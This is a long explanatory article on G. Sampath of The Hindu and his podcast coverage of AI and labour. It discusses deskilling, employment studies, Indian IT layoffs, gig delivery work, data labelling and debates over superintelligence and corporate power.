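# G. Sampath of The Hindu on AI, labour and capitalism

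## Who is G. Sampath, and where does he write and speak about AI?

G. Sampath is an Indian journalist, satirist and podcast host who works in Delhi for The Hindu, one of India's main English-language daily newspapers. His subjects include labour rights, welfare, caste conflict, politics, culture and technology, and a small part of his work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2025 he hosted an episode about generative AI and labour on In Focus, the newspaper's current affairs interview podcast, and a handful of his other episodes concern technology companies and state surveillance. He has covered AI mostly by interviewing other people, and no signed column by him on the subject has come to light.

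### Career

Before joining The Hindu, Sampath was Books Editor at the newspaper Daily News and Analysis (DNA) and a columnist for Livemint, the website of the business daily Mint. Manthan, a forum for public talks, lists both posts without dates. It also says Sampath has a master's degree in English literature and was a Robert Bosch Media Ambassador in 2016.

The episode notes of The Hindu's *In Focus* (2022) credit Sampath as Social Affairs Editor in early 2022. He still had that title on 1 August 2025, according to the credits collected on ivy.fm's podcast directory page *Podcasts about sampath*, but by 22 August he was credited as "Podcast Editor". The Bangalore Literature Festival's undated speaker biography, *G Sampath*, lists both posts. He most likely took on the podcasts in addition to his older job, but whether he still holds both at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

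Sampath comes to AI from the social affairs desk, so it is unsurprising that he would ask about jobs. But a beat is an assignment, so we can't infer his answers from it.

### "Allegedly" and the books

Many readers know Sampath best for "Allegedly", his satirical Sunday column. In May 2021, during India's second wave of Covid-19, the Readers' Editor of The Hindu, who comments on the paper's own journalism, devoted part of an article to it. He placed Sampath's humour in the tradition of Charlie Chaplin, as comedy that draws attention to social and political problems and leaves readers thinking after they laugh. He singled out a 9 May column that treated the government's failure to supply enough medical oxygen as a dystopia. Another, from 23 April, advised that "if you move faster than a coronavirus, it can never catch you", and listed absurd things citizens should do to protect the official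 "positive narrative". The praise comes from a colleague, so it is weak evidence of the column's quality, but it is useful as a description of Sampath's method, in which the narrator adopts an official line and follows it until it becomes absurd.

Sampath was already making fun of work in his first book, *How to Make Enemies and Offend People*, which Penguin Viking published in 2013. It collects columns from several years, and he dedicated it to freedom of speech and "the Right to Offend". Rosamma Thomas, who reviewed it for the news agency IANS in Business Standard's *Prickly, provocative*, found it flippant, absurd and too rich to read in one sitting. She thought his list of ten qualities of the "model employee" belonged on office walls. This employee never asks for leave or a raise and "dies the day he is due to retire", or, if he dies sooner, does so after a three-month notice period.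 Another column is titled "How Gross is Your Gross Domestic Product", and in a third Sampath asks whether traffic jams might be desirable.

He has since published *Autoplay: Not-so Stories* (2017) and edited *The Pleasure Principle*, though neither title suggests an interest in machines or labour.

No essay has turned up in which Sampath sets out, in earnest and under his own name, what he thinks of Marx or of capitalism as a system. The model-employee column shows that he found employers' demands on workers worth mocking more than a decade ago, and the GDP column suggests some impatience with how economists measure economies. It would be a stretch to infer a theory of capitalism from either, since a Marxist, a liberal who dislikes bad managers, or anyone who has had a bad manager could joke about notice periods.

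### How an In Focus episode works

Sampath described his work as a podcaster in The Hindu's *The difference between a podcast 'interview' and a media interview* (2023). He wrote that most journalists who make podcasts have probably had no formal training in it. When he tries to explain what he does, people tend to reply that he basically does audio interviews, and he answers, "Well, not exactly." According to the standfirst, the podcast is more demanding than the ordinary media interview, though less stressful in some ways and "uniquely rewarding".

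An episode normally starts from something in the news and has a question as its headline. The published notes give the background in a paragraph or two, list the questions for discussion, and name the guest, the host and the editor. Most episodes have one guest, who may be a lawyer, an academic, an activist or another journalist from the paper.

An episode from early 2022 shows the same pattern on a technological subject. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had proposed "Federated Digital Identities", a scheme to link a citizen's tax, driving, travel and other identity numbers to a single one. Sampath put the questions listed in the episode notes to Srinivas Kodali, a researcher on data standards and the internet: why India needs the scheme, whether the country's digital administration respects the constitutional principles that bind ordinary government, and whether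 citizens should worry about privacy or surveillance. Kodali's answers are his own views. Only the choice to treat a technical standard as a matter between the state and its citizens can be credited to Sampath, and he shares that credit with his producers.

He is also a generalist. The Hindu's *In Focus* listing for 17 April to 24 May 2025 has seventeen episodes, and Sampath hosted ten of them. Those ten cover the fighting between India and Pakistan, American talks with Iran, a caste census, a disputed poem, the physics of the monsoon and the draw for the French Open. None is about AI. Someone who covers so many subjects will cover AI eventually, so one episode on it is weak evidence of a preoccupation.

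The podcast has other hosts. Zubeda Hamid presented four of the seventeen episodes, mostly on health, and Nivedita V presented two, including a long conversation about who decides what social media platforms take down. That conversation overlaps with Sampath's interest in technology and state power, but it isn't evidence about him.

### What each format can show

A signed essay is the best evidence of a writer's opinion, because the writer asserts the claims and answers for them. That kind of evidence is missing for Sampath's views on AI. His 2023 article on podcasting is signed and sincere, but it is about his trade rather than AI.

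The targets of Sampath's satire are a better guide to his views than its literal claims. His column about outrunning a virus doesn't show that he believes people can do it. The column mocks official cheerfulness in the middle of mass death, and a reader can fairly infer that he thought the cheerfulness indecent. Each further inference is less certain, such as concluding from his mockery of a government's handling of oxygen that he holds a particular view on how governments should run health care.

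Sampath's own views are even harder to infer from his interview questions. A question shows what the host thought worth asking, and sometimes what he took for granted. In July 2025 Sampath hosted an episode on the international university rankings of the British company QS, whose results the Indian government was celebrating. The question in the headline was whether the rankings were "meaningful or just window dressing", and the one in the notes was what idea of a university they measured. The wording suggests doubt, but an interviewer may express doubt to give the guest something to argue against, or because listeners share it. The guest was Anita Rampal, a former dean of education at Delhi University, and her conclusions were her own. If Sampath asked the same kind of question across many episodes, that would be better evidence of his views than any single question.

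The episode notes carry no byline, so they need separate care. The notes for an April 2025 episode on India's new Income Tax Bill include warnings about "a regime of tax surveillance" and officials gaining access to a person's whole digital life on mere suspicion. They attribute these claims to privacy and tax experts, though a quick reader could mistake them for the host's opinion. The notes for an August 2025 episode on an earthquake in Russia end with a correction that the speakers said "Richter scale" when they meant the moment magnitude scale. Someone, not necessarily Sampath, added this after the recording.

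Guests' answers are their own, even when the host doesn't object to them. Hosts let answers pass for many reasons, including lack of time.

### Some terms

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code after training on large amounts of existing material. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the familiar example. Most of this material is other people's work, so disputes about generative AI and labour often concern writers and artists as well as the workers a system might replace.

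Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. It comes up in arguments about existential risk from AI, which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control over the future.

Platform work, such as delivery riding or app-based taxi driving, consists of paid tasks that a company assigns and manages through an app or website, often without an employment contract. People fight over the missing contract because minimum wages and paid leave usually depend on a worker's legal status. Deccan Herald, a newspaper in Bengaluru, describes how countries have dealt with this differently. The UK Supreme Court classed Uber drivers as "workers" entitled to minimum wages and paid leave, and Spain's Rider Law treats food-delivery riders as employees. India's Code on Social Security, 2020, recognises gig and platform workers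 as a separate category and makes them eligible for social security schemes that the state designs. Draft rules would first require a minimum amount of work, such as 90 days with one company. These provisions offer much less than employee status and don't settle the question of wages.

Political economy is the study of who owns and controls production, who does the work and who gets the gains.

### AI as a question of political economy

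To treat AI as a question of political economy is to ask those things about it: who owns the models and the computers, whose labour went into them, who decides how a workplace uses them, and who keeps the money they save. Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week to produce what a firm sells, and new software halves the labour required. The firm could cut everyone to 20 hours on the same weekly pay. It could also dismiss five people, keep the other five on 40 hours, and pocket five wages. The software is the same in both cases and so is the output. What differs is who had the power to choose. (There is a third possibility, which optimists stress: the product gets cheaper, sales double, and all ten keep their jobs and their hours.)

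Indian commentary on AI includes similar arguments. In *AI and Employment*, the economist Prabhat Patnaik expects AI to cause massive unemployment, but ties the problem "exclusively" to its use under capitalism, which he contrasts with a society that shares out both work and product. National Herald's *Book extract*, taken from a book on AI, quotes the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, so that profits soar and most people get poorer. He adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." There is no record of Sampath endorsing either man's view.

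The approach also doesn't commit anyone to a forecast of mass unemployment. In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Larry Liu discusses Karl Marx and the English economist David Ricardo, who wrote about machinery half a century before *Capital*. In Liu's reading, both men thought that capitalism by its own logic uses technology to displace workers and make their jobs less secure. Yet Marx did not believe that high technological unemployment was possible under capitalism, however advanced the machines. People could lose good jobs and find worse ones with little change in the unemployment rate. Testing a claim about AI and labour therefore requires looking at pay, hours and security as well as the number of jobs.

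Other people ask what an AI system more capable than its makers might do. In *Could AI destroy humanity?*, a September episode of an Indian news podcast, Rajendran and Prasanna (2026) asked whether AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, or whether technology companies are using the fear to gain more control over the technology. Both could be true, since companies may profit from a well-founded fear. Hinton, who blames capitalism for the coming job losses, also warns that AI systems might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. A journalist can ask about owners and wages without taking a position on superintelligence.

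## What does Sampath ask about generative AI and workers?

In the spring of 2025, people used ChatGPT to flood the internet with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese director Hayao Miyazaki's animation studio. Those pictures prompted Sampath's In Focus episode on AI and labour, *What does Generative AI mean for the working classes?* (2025), which The Hindu released on 10 April. It is a 52-minute conversation with Jason Resnikoff, an American historian of labour and technology at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. The episode notes contrast the skill and hard labour of Ghibli's hand-drawn originals with the ease of the imitations, and list three questions. One is whether generative AI continues the history of automation and deskilling, which means reorganising a job so that it needs less skill, usually reducing the worker's pay and bargaining power. The others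 are whether employers will use it to watch workers more closely, and what will become of the "creator-economy", the people who earn their living by making things for an online audience.

Sampath's choice of Resnikoff as a guest suggests that he didn't see the Ghibli pictures mainly as a copyright problem, since he would then probably have invited a lawyer. The wording of his questions is weaker evidence of what he thinks, because anyone who had prepared by reading Resnikoff's article *Contesting the Idea of Progress* would have asked much the same ones. In that article, published in the journal New Labor Forum, apparently in 2024, Resnikoff had already described AI as "yet another chapter" in a longer story and worker surveillance as its most revolutionary aspect.

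Resnikoff has set out his position in that article, a book and two interviews, but none of these records what he told Sampath.

### Resnikoff on automation

*Labor's End* (2022) is about the idea of automation in the United States after the Second World War. In Resnikoff's account, a vice-president of production at Ford coined the word "automation" while the company was retooling, and the word made a policy of fighting unions and worsening conditions look like the natural development of industry. The machines did change, but what managers called automation made work faster and worse as often as it replaced a person with a machine.

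Office computers are probably Resnikoff's best case. Manufacturers promised that the machines would shrink the clerical payroll. Employers then replaced skilled secretaries and clerks with large numbers of poorly paid women who used key-punch machines to make the cards that fed the computers. In University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor’s End*, he recalls being surprised that the computer required more clerical workers. Desktop computers later let companies shift typing and filing to middle managers.

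Meatpacking workers fared worse. Their union let companies bring in power tools in return for somewhat better retirement benefits and a right to transfer between jobs. Workers who lost their jobs in the speed-up went to retraining programmes, which the union's president later described as "training people so that they could be unemployed at a higher level of skill".

Resnikoff thinks employers now use "AI" as they once used "automation", to tell a story in which technology makes the decisions and managers merely carry them out. In Checa's *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, an interview from November 2025, he accepts that machines can replace labour and welcomes any that make a job safer or more humane. But he criticises unions for having stopped asking for a say in which machines their members use.

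He also described large language models in that interview as useful but "narrow tools", which was already hard to defend. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a test in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on economically valuable tasks, and the systems have improved since. The argument about employers doesn't depend on the technology being weak, because a firm can break up a job as easily with a powerful tool as with a poor one. But Resnikoff also expects employers to degrade skilled jobs far more often than they abolish them, and that forecast becomes less plausible as the tools improve.

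### How deskilling works

In an invented example, preparing a contract takes eight hours. Two of the hours need a skill worth 50 an hour, and the other six are routine work worth 15 an hour. If one skilled worker earns 50 for every hour, the job costs the employer 8 × 50 = 400. If the employer splits it between two people at these rates, it costs 2 × 50 + 6 × 15 = 190. The employer saves 210 without any new machine, by no longer paying a skilled wage for routine hours.

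Now suppose the firm does four such jobs a day, and that software can do the routine part for 10 a job.

| Arrangement | People at work | Daily pay | Software | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers do whole jobs | 4 skilled | 400 each | 0 | 1,600 |
| The firm splits the jobs | 1 skilled, 3 routine | 400 and 120 | 0 | 760 |
| Software does the routine hours | 1 skilled | 400 | 40 | 440 |
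| Software does everything | none | none | its price | its price |

The split deskills the work without changing the number of jobs. There are still four, but three of them now pay 120 a day instead of 400. Once software takes over the routine hours, those three jobs disappear, and the remaining skilled worker finishes four contracts a day instead of one. The software replaces the skilled worker too only in the last row. A firm may well pass through all four rows in order, because work that someone has already separated out and written down as a routine is easier to hand to a machine.

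In practice, splitting up work saves less than this, because handing it over takes time and a skilled person often notices a mistake in a contract while doing the dull part.

Liu explains that Ricardo and Marx disagreed about what happens to workers like the three who lost the routine jobs. Ricardo saw that a machine could raise an owner's profits while shrinking the total paid in wages. In the example, the firm saves 320 a day by replacing the three workers with software. Whether they find work again depends on whether the owners spend that money on something that needs labour, such as menial servants or wars, two of Ricardo's examples. Marx expected displaced workers to compete for the remaining jobs, which lowers wages and gives employers less reason to buy machines. If the software cost 60 a job, it would stop being worth buying once the routine wage fell below 10 an hour. This is why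 Marx doubted that machines would cause mass unemployment, a danger that Ricardo took seriously.

Liu thinks events so far support Marx. But the mechanism works only if the machine is expensive. If the software costs 10 a job, the routine wage would have to fall below 1.67 an hour for people to undercut it, and nobody can live on that. Cheap AI is therefore a harder test of Marx's view than the textile machinery he and Ricardo wrote about.

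### Watching workers

Splitting a job into small tasks also makes the work easier to time. Resnikoff writes that digital platforms aren't particularly good workers but are "very effective bosses". He cites the algorithms Amazon uses to speed up warehouse work and the ride-hailing apps that speed up drivers. Liu adds that Amazon has used software to automatically dismiss delivery workers who miss preset targets, such as a delivery time.

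These examples are only loosely related to the question about generative AI in the episode notes. The systems that Resnikoff and Liu describe track and schedule people, and firms used them before ChatGPT existed. A language model could take the practice further because it can read every email and call transcript in an office, which a supervisor can't. That fear is reasonable, but it isn't yet supported by measurements.

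Indian evidence is especially thin. In October 2026 the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, published a white paper on AI and Indian jobs, which The Hindu reported under a headline saying it "flags surveillance, work stress". According to Deshmukh's (2026) Japanese summary of that report, *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, the researchers listed workplace monitoring, work intensity and burnout as subjects needing more study. They conceded that their framework hardly touches job quality because India has so little data on it, so eighteen months after Sampath's episode it was still unclear how much AI had increased the monitoring of Indian employees.

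### People who live by creative work

Resnikoff has written more about screenwriters than about illustrators. When the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, its members at first wanted to keep language models out of their work completely. Resnikoff admired that demand, but he calls the protection they won for their credits and pay a "half measure". He expected studios to divide the job between people who feed scenarios into a machine and "finishers" who polish the resulting script, rather than replace writers outright.

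In the invented example, the firm would rename the two skilled hours "checking" and pay 20 an hour for them instead of 50. Each job would then cost 2 × 20 + 10 = 50. The work may need as much judgement as before, but the worker can no longer argue for being paid for that judgement.

The Ghibli pictures are a different case because nobody divided an animator's job into parts. People who couldn't draw typed a request and got a picture, usually for fun. They would never have hired an animator, so the direct loss of wages was probably close to zero. Illustrators who sell small commissions have more to fear than Studio Ghibli, because their customers may settle for a cheap imitation.

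*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where freelance writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. In other research, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Deskilling could explain why earnings on the platform fell more than jobs, but so could each writer getting fewer hours. The platform figures date from early 2023, before much better systems were available.

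### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, and followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks, and compared how employment changed in each group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

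Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure is that employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job loss.

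Firms made this adjustment mostly by hiring fewer young people and partly by dismissing workers. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. It is flat or rising where they use AI more to help them do the work themselves. Base pay has barely changed.

That last finding fits poorly with the deskilling account, which predicts worse-paid jobs. American firms seem to be moving to the table's third row, where software does the routine work and firms don't hire the people who would once have done it. But a payroll study of full-time staff could easily miss deskilling. If a firm stops hiring juniors and sends the work to freelancers or a contractor abroad, the data show only the drop in junior hiring. Resnikoff similarly objects that productivity studies leave out the people who take on the lower-paid work.

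Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates which allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

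Remote work is a serious rival explanation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that remote work makes junior staff costlier to train, and its rise slightly predated generative AI. But the Stanford gap remains after controlling for remote work, and by the same measure it widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Because the gap has kept growing as AI improves, there is more reason to suspect AI than if it had opened during the pandemic and then stayed the same.

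Other studies have mixed results. The International AI Safety Report cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes a fall in the number of young workers in exposed occupations without higher unemployment among them, which again suggests that some young people were never hired. But *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites one study that found gains in both jobs and wages for younger workers after AI spread. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that entry-level hiring has fallen, with AI a probable but unproven part of the cause.

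### Call centres and Indian technology firms

Call centres matter more to India than American payrolls do, and they are an obvious place to look for AI replacing workers, since chatbots answer queries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The timing is consistent with AI replacing workers, but it doesn't rule out weak demand or a move to other channels.

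The Philippines is a counterexample so far. J.C. Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that outsourcing there is still growing, with about 1.9 million workers in 2025, and that the difficulty is in entry-level openings. His figure covers more than call centres, so it doesn't contradict Revelio's.

India's four biggest software and outsourcing companies, TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro, cut a net 9,100 people between April and June 2026, according to NDTV's opinion piece *Age Of The Pink Slip*. That is a small number in an industry of nearly 6 million workers. But these firms have long hired graduates in bulk, and now they no longer recruit enough people to replace those who leave.

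The causes are in dispute. *Future Ready or Ruthless*, from The Morning Brief, reported that when TCS announced about 12,000 layoffs in 2025, it blamed a skills gap instead of automation. Many of the roles that no longer fitted were middle and senior ones, whereas in America the young have borne the loss. Resnikoff would not quite have predicted TCS's explanation, since the company could easily have blamed AI and chose not to, but he would recognise its decision to blame workers' skills. SuperKalam (2025), an exam-preparation site summarising an article in The Hindu, lists AI as a cause alongside costlier American visas and cautious spending by clients.

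The IIT Madras researchers come closest to addressing the deskilling question in an Indian setting. As IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026) reports, they divide affected jobs into those where the human remains in charge and uses AI as a tool, and those where AI has taken over most of the skills and the human mainly validates its output. The second kind is the Indian back-office equivalent of the screenwriter's "finisher". They also worry about training, because recruits used to learn the judgement that senior work requires by resetting passwords, checking basic contracts and writing routine code. Firms could have juniors supervise the AI and correct its errors, but Deshmukh notes that the researchers leave open whether firms will do this or just hire fewer juniors.

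### Productivity and pay

The optimistic case begins with higher output per worker. Resnikoff himself cites a study in which call-centre workers with an AI tool handled 14.2% more calls than colleagues without one, and another in which consultants' productivity rose by 12.2%. The gain is far larger in the invented example, where the skilled worker produces four contracts a day instead of one. Someone that productive can ask for more than 50 an hour, and cheaper contracts may bring in more orders. AI may also open foreign markets to workers. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier, which would help Indian and Filipino staff who serve customers abroad.

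Resnikoff replies that such tools raise output by making people work faster, or by passing the work to lower-paid people outside the study. He gives little evidence for this. The number of calls handled doesn't show whether the software helped workers or hurried them, and the answer may differ between two call centres with the same software. As for whether gains in output raise pay, researchers in Denmark found that workers had adopted chatbots widely and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings in either direction.

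The Hindu has published an op-ed on how to share such gains, "Should robots be nationalised?", by Pizzati (2017), a writer and professor of communication theory. He wanted India at least to discuss public ownership of robots. He also suggested a "job permit" for each privately owned robot, with 30% of the revenue from its work going to the pension funds of the people it had made redundant.

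## What does he say about technology companies, unseen workers and superintelligence?

Pizzati's plan needs a government willing to tax robot owners and give the money to workers. Sampath has questioned governments about technology at least as often as he has questioned companies, though most of this work isn't about AI. His episodes on Brazil's ban on Elon Musk's platform X and on an Indian government phone app concern older technology, and only one episode, on automated trolling, is close to the topic of AI.

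### Companies and the state

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, which had more than 22 million users in the country, at the end of August 2024. Musk had repeatedly defied court orders to block far-right accounts that were allegedly spreading disinformation, and had then refused to appoint a legal representative in Brazil. The judge, Alexandre de Moraes, also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,850) a day for anyone who reached the site through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

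Sampath discussed the ban a few days later with Jyoti Panday of the Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the episode notes, The Hindu asks whether the ban was censorship, as Musk claimed, and whether an American owner should publicly back a political faction in another country. It also asks whether a multinational can expect to operate without obeying local law, and what India might learn from the case. Most of these questions are harder on Musk than on the court. The Hindu mentions the fine on VPN users but asks nothing about it, although a critic of state power would probably start with that fine, since it punished ordinary people for using a website. X later paid its own fines and appointed a representative, and the court lifted the ban that October.

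Sampath's guest for the January 2022 episode on trolling was Samarth Bansal, an independent journalist. The Indian news site The Wire had reported that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, had a secret app called Tek Fog that could hijack social media and automate hate against thousands of accounts. The questions listed by The Hindu include how automated trolling works, whether it is "really scalable", and what the story meant for investigative journalism.

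The question about scale was a good one. Trolling operations use software to post from many accounts in a burst, because platforms promote topics that rise suddenly. But if a thousand accounts post the same few sentences, the platform can find and delete them together. Language models make detection easier to avoid, since they can word every post differently at almost no cost. So a problem that involved fairly simple software in 2022 now partly involves generative AI.

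In October 2022 The Wire retracted a series about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It then took its Tek Fog reports offline for review, because one of their authors had also worked on the Meta series. The reports can't now serve as evidence that the BJP had such a tool, and neither can Sampath's episode, which discussed the allegation without confirming it.

In December 2025 Sampath talked to Apar Gupta, founder director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, about a government order. India's Department of Telecommunications had ordered smartphone manufacturers to install an app called Sanchar Saathi on all new devices and to make sure that nobody disabled its functions. The department said the app would protect people from fraud and phone theft, but digital rights activists and opposition politicians called the order an attempt to vastly expand state surveillance.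 The government revoked the order within two days, saying that more people were now accepting the app. The Hindu asked in the episode's headline whether India was "lowering expectations on consent and privacy".

The headline's emphasis on consent seems right, regardless of what the app did in December 2025. An app for recovering stolen phones can help people who choose to install it, but if they can't remove it, the state has software permanently on every device, and a later update could change what that software does.

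Sampath had raised similar questions before. In December 2021 the postal department proposed a unique digital code, based on geographical coordinates, for every address in India. A few weeks before their episode on linked identity numbers, he and the data researcher Srinivas Kodali discussed who would benefit from the codes and whether they would make surveillance easier. Three episodes over four years on the state's digital schemes, each with a question about privacy or consent, are better evidence of a lasting concern than any one of them, though they don't show what he would do about it.

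Sampath is not the only one at The Hindu interested in who gains from technology. *Is GPT-5 a revolution or hype?* (2025), an episode presented by another host, asked who builds AI models and at what cost, who profits, and what follows if a handful of people decide "how billions will live, work and learn". It comes closer to a political economy of AI than the episodes on X or Sanchar Saathi do.

### Delivery workers

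There is no known column or episode by Sampath about delivery riders. The nearest is a July 2025 episode in which he interviewed his colleague A.M. Jigeesh about a general strike. The unions were protesting against, among other things, new codes that replaced 29 labour laws. The Hindu lists questions about why the unions were striking years after Parliament passed the codes, what they wanted, and what the strike would achieve. Jigeesh hosted the In Focus episode on ten-minute grocery delivery some months later.

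The number of people who work through apps in India is uncertain. PRS Legislative Research's *State Legislative Brief* cites an estimate by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, of 7.7 million gig workers in 2020–21, or 1.5% of the workforce, rising to 23.5 million by 2029–30. In February 2026, BBC World Service's *Why are gig workers in India protesting?* put the figure at 12 million and expected 24 million by 2030. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, while NITI Aayog's original projection required only about 13%. If the two counts are comparable, growth has been slower than the government expected.

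A delivery app does much of what a supervisor would do. When a customer orders dinner, the software estimates how long the restaurant will take, looks for nearby riders, and offers the job to one of them, who has a short time to accept. The app then sets the route and expected arrival time, tracks the rider's phone, and prompts the customer for a rating. It combines ratings, refusals and late arrivals into a record that can affect which jobs the rider sees next. Companies often use machine learning for the predictions, but none of this requires generative AI.

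Pay usually depends on completed orders, with bonuses for reaching a target. In an invented example, a rider gets 40 rupees an order and a bonus of 200 for finishing 25 in a day, and spends 14 rupees an order on fuel and wear. If the rider completes 25 orders in ten hours, the day's income is 1,000 + 200 − 350 = 850 rupees. If the company then signs up more riders and this one gets only 20 orders in the same ten hours, the income drops to 800 − 280 = 520 rupees, which is nearly two-fifths less money for a fifth fewer orders. Customers get their dinner sooner because more riders are waiting, but the company doesn't pay for that waiting, as it would if it paid by the hour.

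In *Digital Bosses*, Madhulika T, Sanjay and Vaidya describe how riders for Zomato and Swiggy, India's two big food-delivery companies, are also penalised for cancelling orders, so they end up working past the hours they had planned. They add that platforms use tracking to identify workers likely to organise a union. India's old industrial disputes law listed unfair labour practices, but surveillance of workers wasn't among them.

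Krishnan (2026), in *India's gig economy*, describes Raju Kumar, a 27-year-old Zomato rider in Delhi who spends close to ten hours a day in traffic. Long days like his led to a strike on 31 December 2025. The Hindu's *Is the 10-minute delivery model necessary?* reports that the workers' unions asked the labour minister to end 10- to 20-minute delivery immediately for safety reasons. Two weeks later, Scroll carried reports that the minister had urged companies to drop the ten-minute claim, and the BBC credits the protesters with getting companies to drop it.

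Dropping the ten-minute claim from advertisements may change less than it seems to, because a rider who earns 40 rupees an order still has a reason to hurry. Paying riders for waiting time, or guaranteeing them a daily minimum, would reduce the hurry.

The law has moved somewhat further. On 21 November 2025, the government announced that the Code on Social Security was in force. The Code allows the government to create a fund for gig and platform workers. PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill* explains that the national government, the states and the platforms may contribute to schemes for these workers, and that a national board recommends and monitors the schemes. Rajasthan passed its own law in 2023, with a register of workers, a welfare board and a fee to finance the benefits, and Bihar passed one in 2025.

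Those laws deal mainly with what happens when a worker is ill, injured or old. Under a 2025 draft bill from the state of Telangana, workers could also ask a platform for information about the automated system that determines their fares, earnings and customer feedback, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary, *The Draft Telangana Gig and Platform Workers (Registration, Social Security, and Welfare)*. A rider in the invented example could then find out whether orders had fallen because of a bad rating or because there were too many riders. Knowing the reason wouldn't raise the pay rate, but it would give a union something to bargain over.

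There is a serious case for app delivery work as a source of income. In *There are no leave options, breaks, or any set working hours*, the People's Archive of Rural India quotes a former porter and shop assistant who liked that delivering for Swiggy took only a bike and a phone and no heavy lifting. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 29 was then 18.5%, according to the government's labour force survey for July to September 2022. For such a worker, the alternative is often casual labour for a contractor who keeps no records, and seldom a salaried job with paid leave.

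Prakash Gupta and Apoorv Kulkarni go further in WageIndicator Foundation's *Social security in India's platform economy*, discussing how platform work could give people more social security than they have now. An app records every job and payment, so a government can collect a small levy on each one, which it can't do with a labourer paid in cash. Both men work at the OMI Foundation, a think tank that began as the research arm of the ride-hailing company Ola, so they have some reason to favour platforms. Their argument is still good, and the state welfare fees are based on it.

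It doesn't show that the pay is adequate. Fairwork India, a research project that rates platforms on working conditions, found evidence of a minimum-wage policy at only two, Bigbasket and Urban Company. SabrangIndia reports that no platform could show that all its workers earned a local living wage after costs. This finding concerns what companies could prove, and some of their workers may well earn more than a living wage. But the companies hold the payment records, so they are in the best position to prove it.

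### People who label data

Data workers label, rate and filter the material used to train and run AI systems. Sampath's episode with Resnikoff touched on "intellectual labour", but the published questions are about workers whom AI might replace or monitor, not the people who help make it. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, estimated that about 70,000 people in India did data annotation at the start of the decade, though the number has very likely changed a great deal since.

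People label data at several stages of making a model. For a system that recognises objects, workers outline pedestrians or tumours in thousands of images, and the model learns to reproduce the outlines. A chatbot first learns by predicting the next word in a huge quantity of text, which needs little labelling. People then write examples of good answers for it to imitate. After that, raters choose the better of two answers to the same request.

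Developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people actually made. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Other workers label violent or sexual material so that filters can learn to catch it, and some of them spend whole shifts reading it.

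AI models now do much of the routine rating, and companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers for the rest. That may reduce poorly paid labelling but still leave people to do the worst of the filtering.

Labelling images resembles delivery work when a website hands out small tasks and pays for each one. The site may check quality by comparing each worker's answer with the majority's. This catches people who click at random, but it also penalises someone who notices a mistake that the others missed. Unlike delivery work, the job can be done from a small town, without a motorcycle or traffic, which is a real advantage for some people. Someone who gets tasks through a website may count as a platform worker under the new code, while someone on the payroll of an outsourcing firm is an ordinary employee.

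### Superintelligence and economic power

No known statement by Sampath addresses superintelligence or existential risk, so there is no basis for saying that he rejects either idea. Readers might assume he does because journalists who ask about wages and surveillance often think that talk of extinction is a distraction.

The digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan also argues that economic power is the real danger, in his December 2025 Noema essay *The Politics of Superintelligence*. In his view, warnings about a future machine draw attention away from the companies that are gaining control now, and flatter those companies by treating them as the only ones able to handle something so dangerous.

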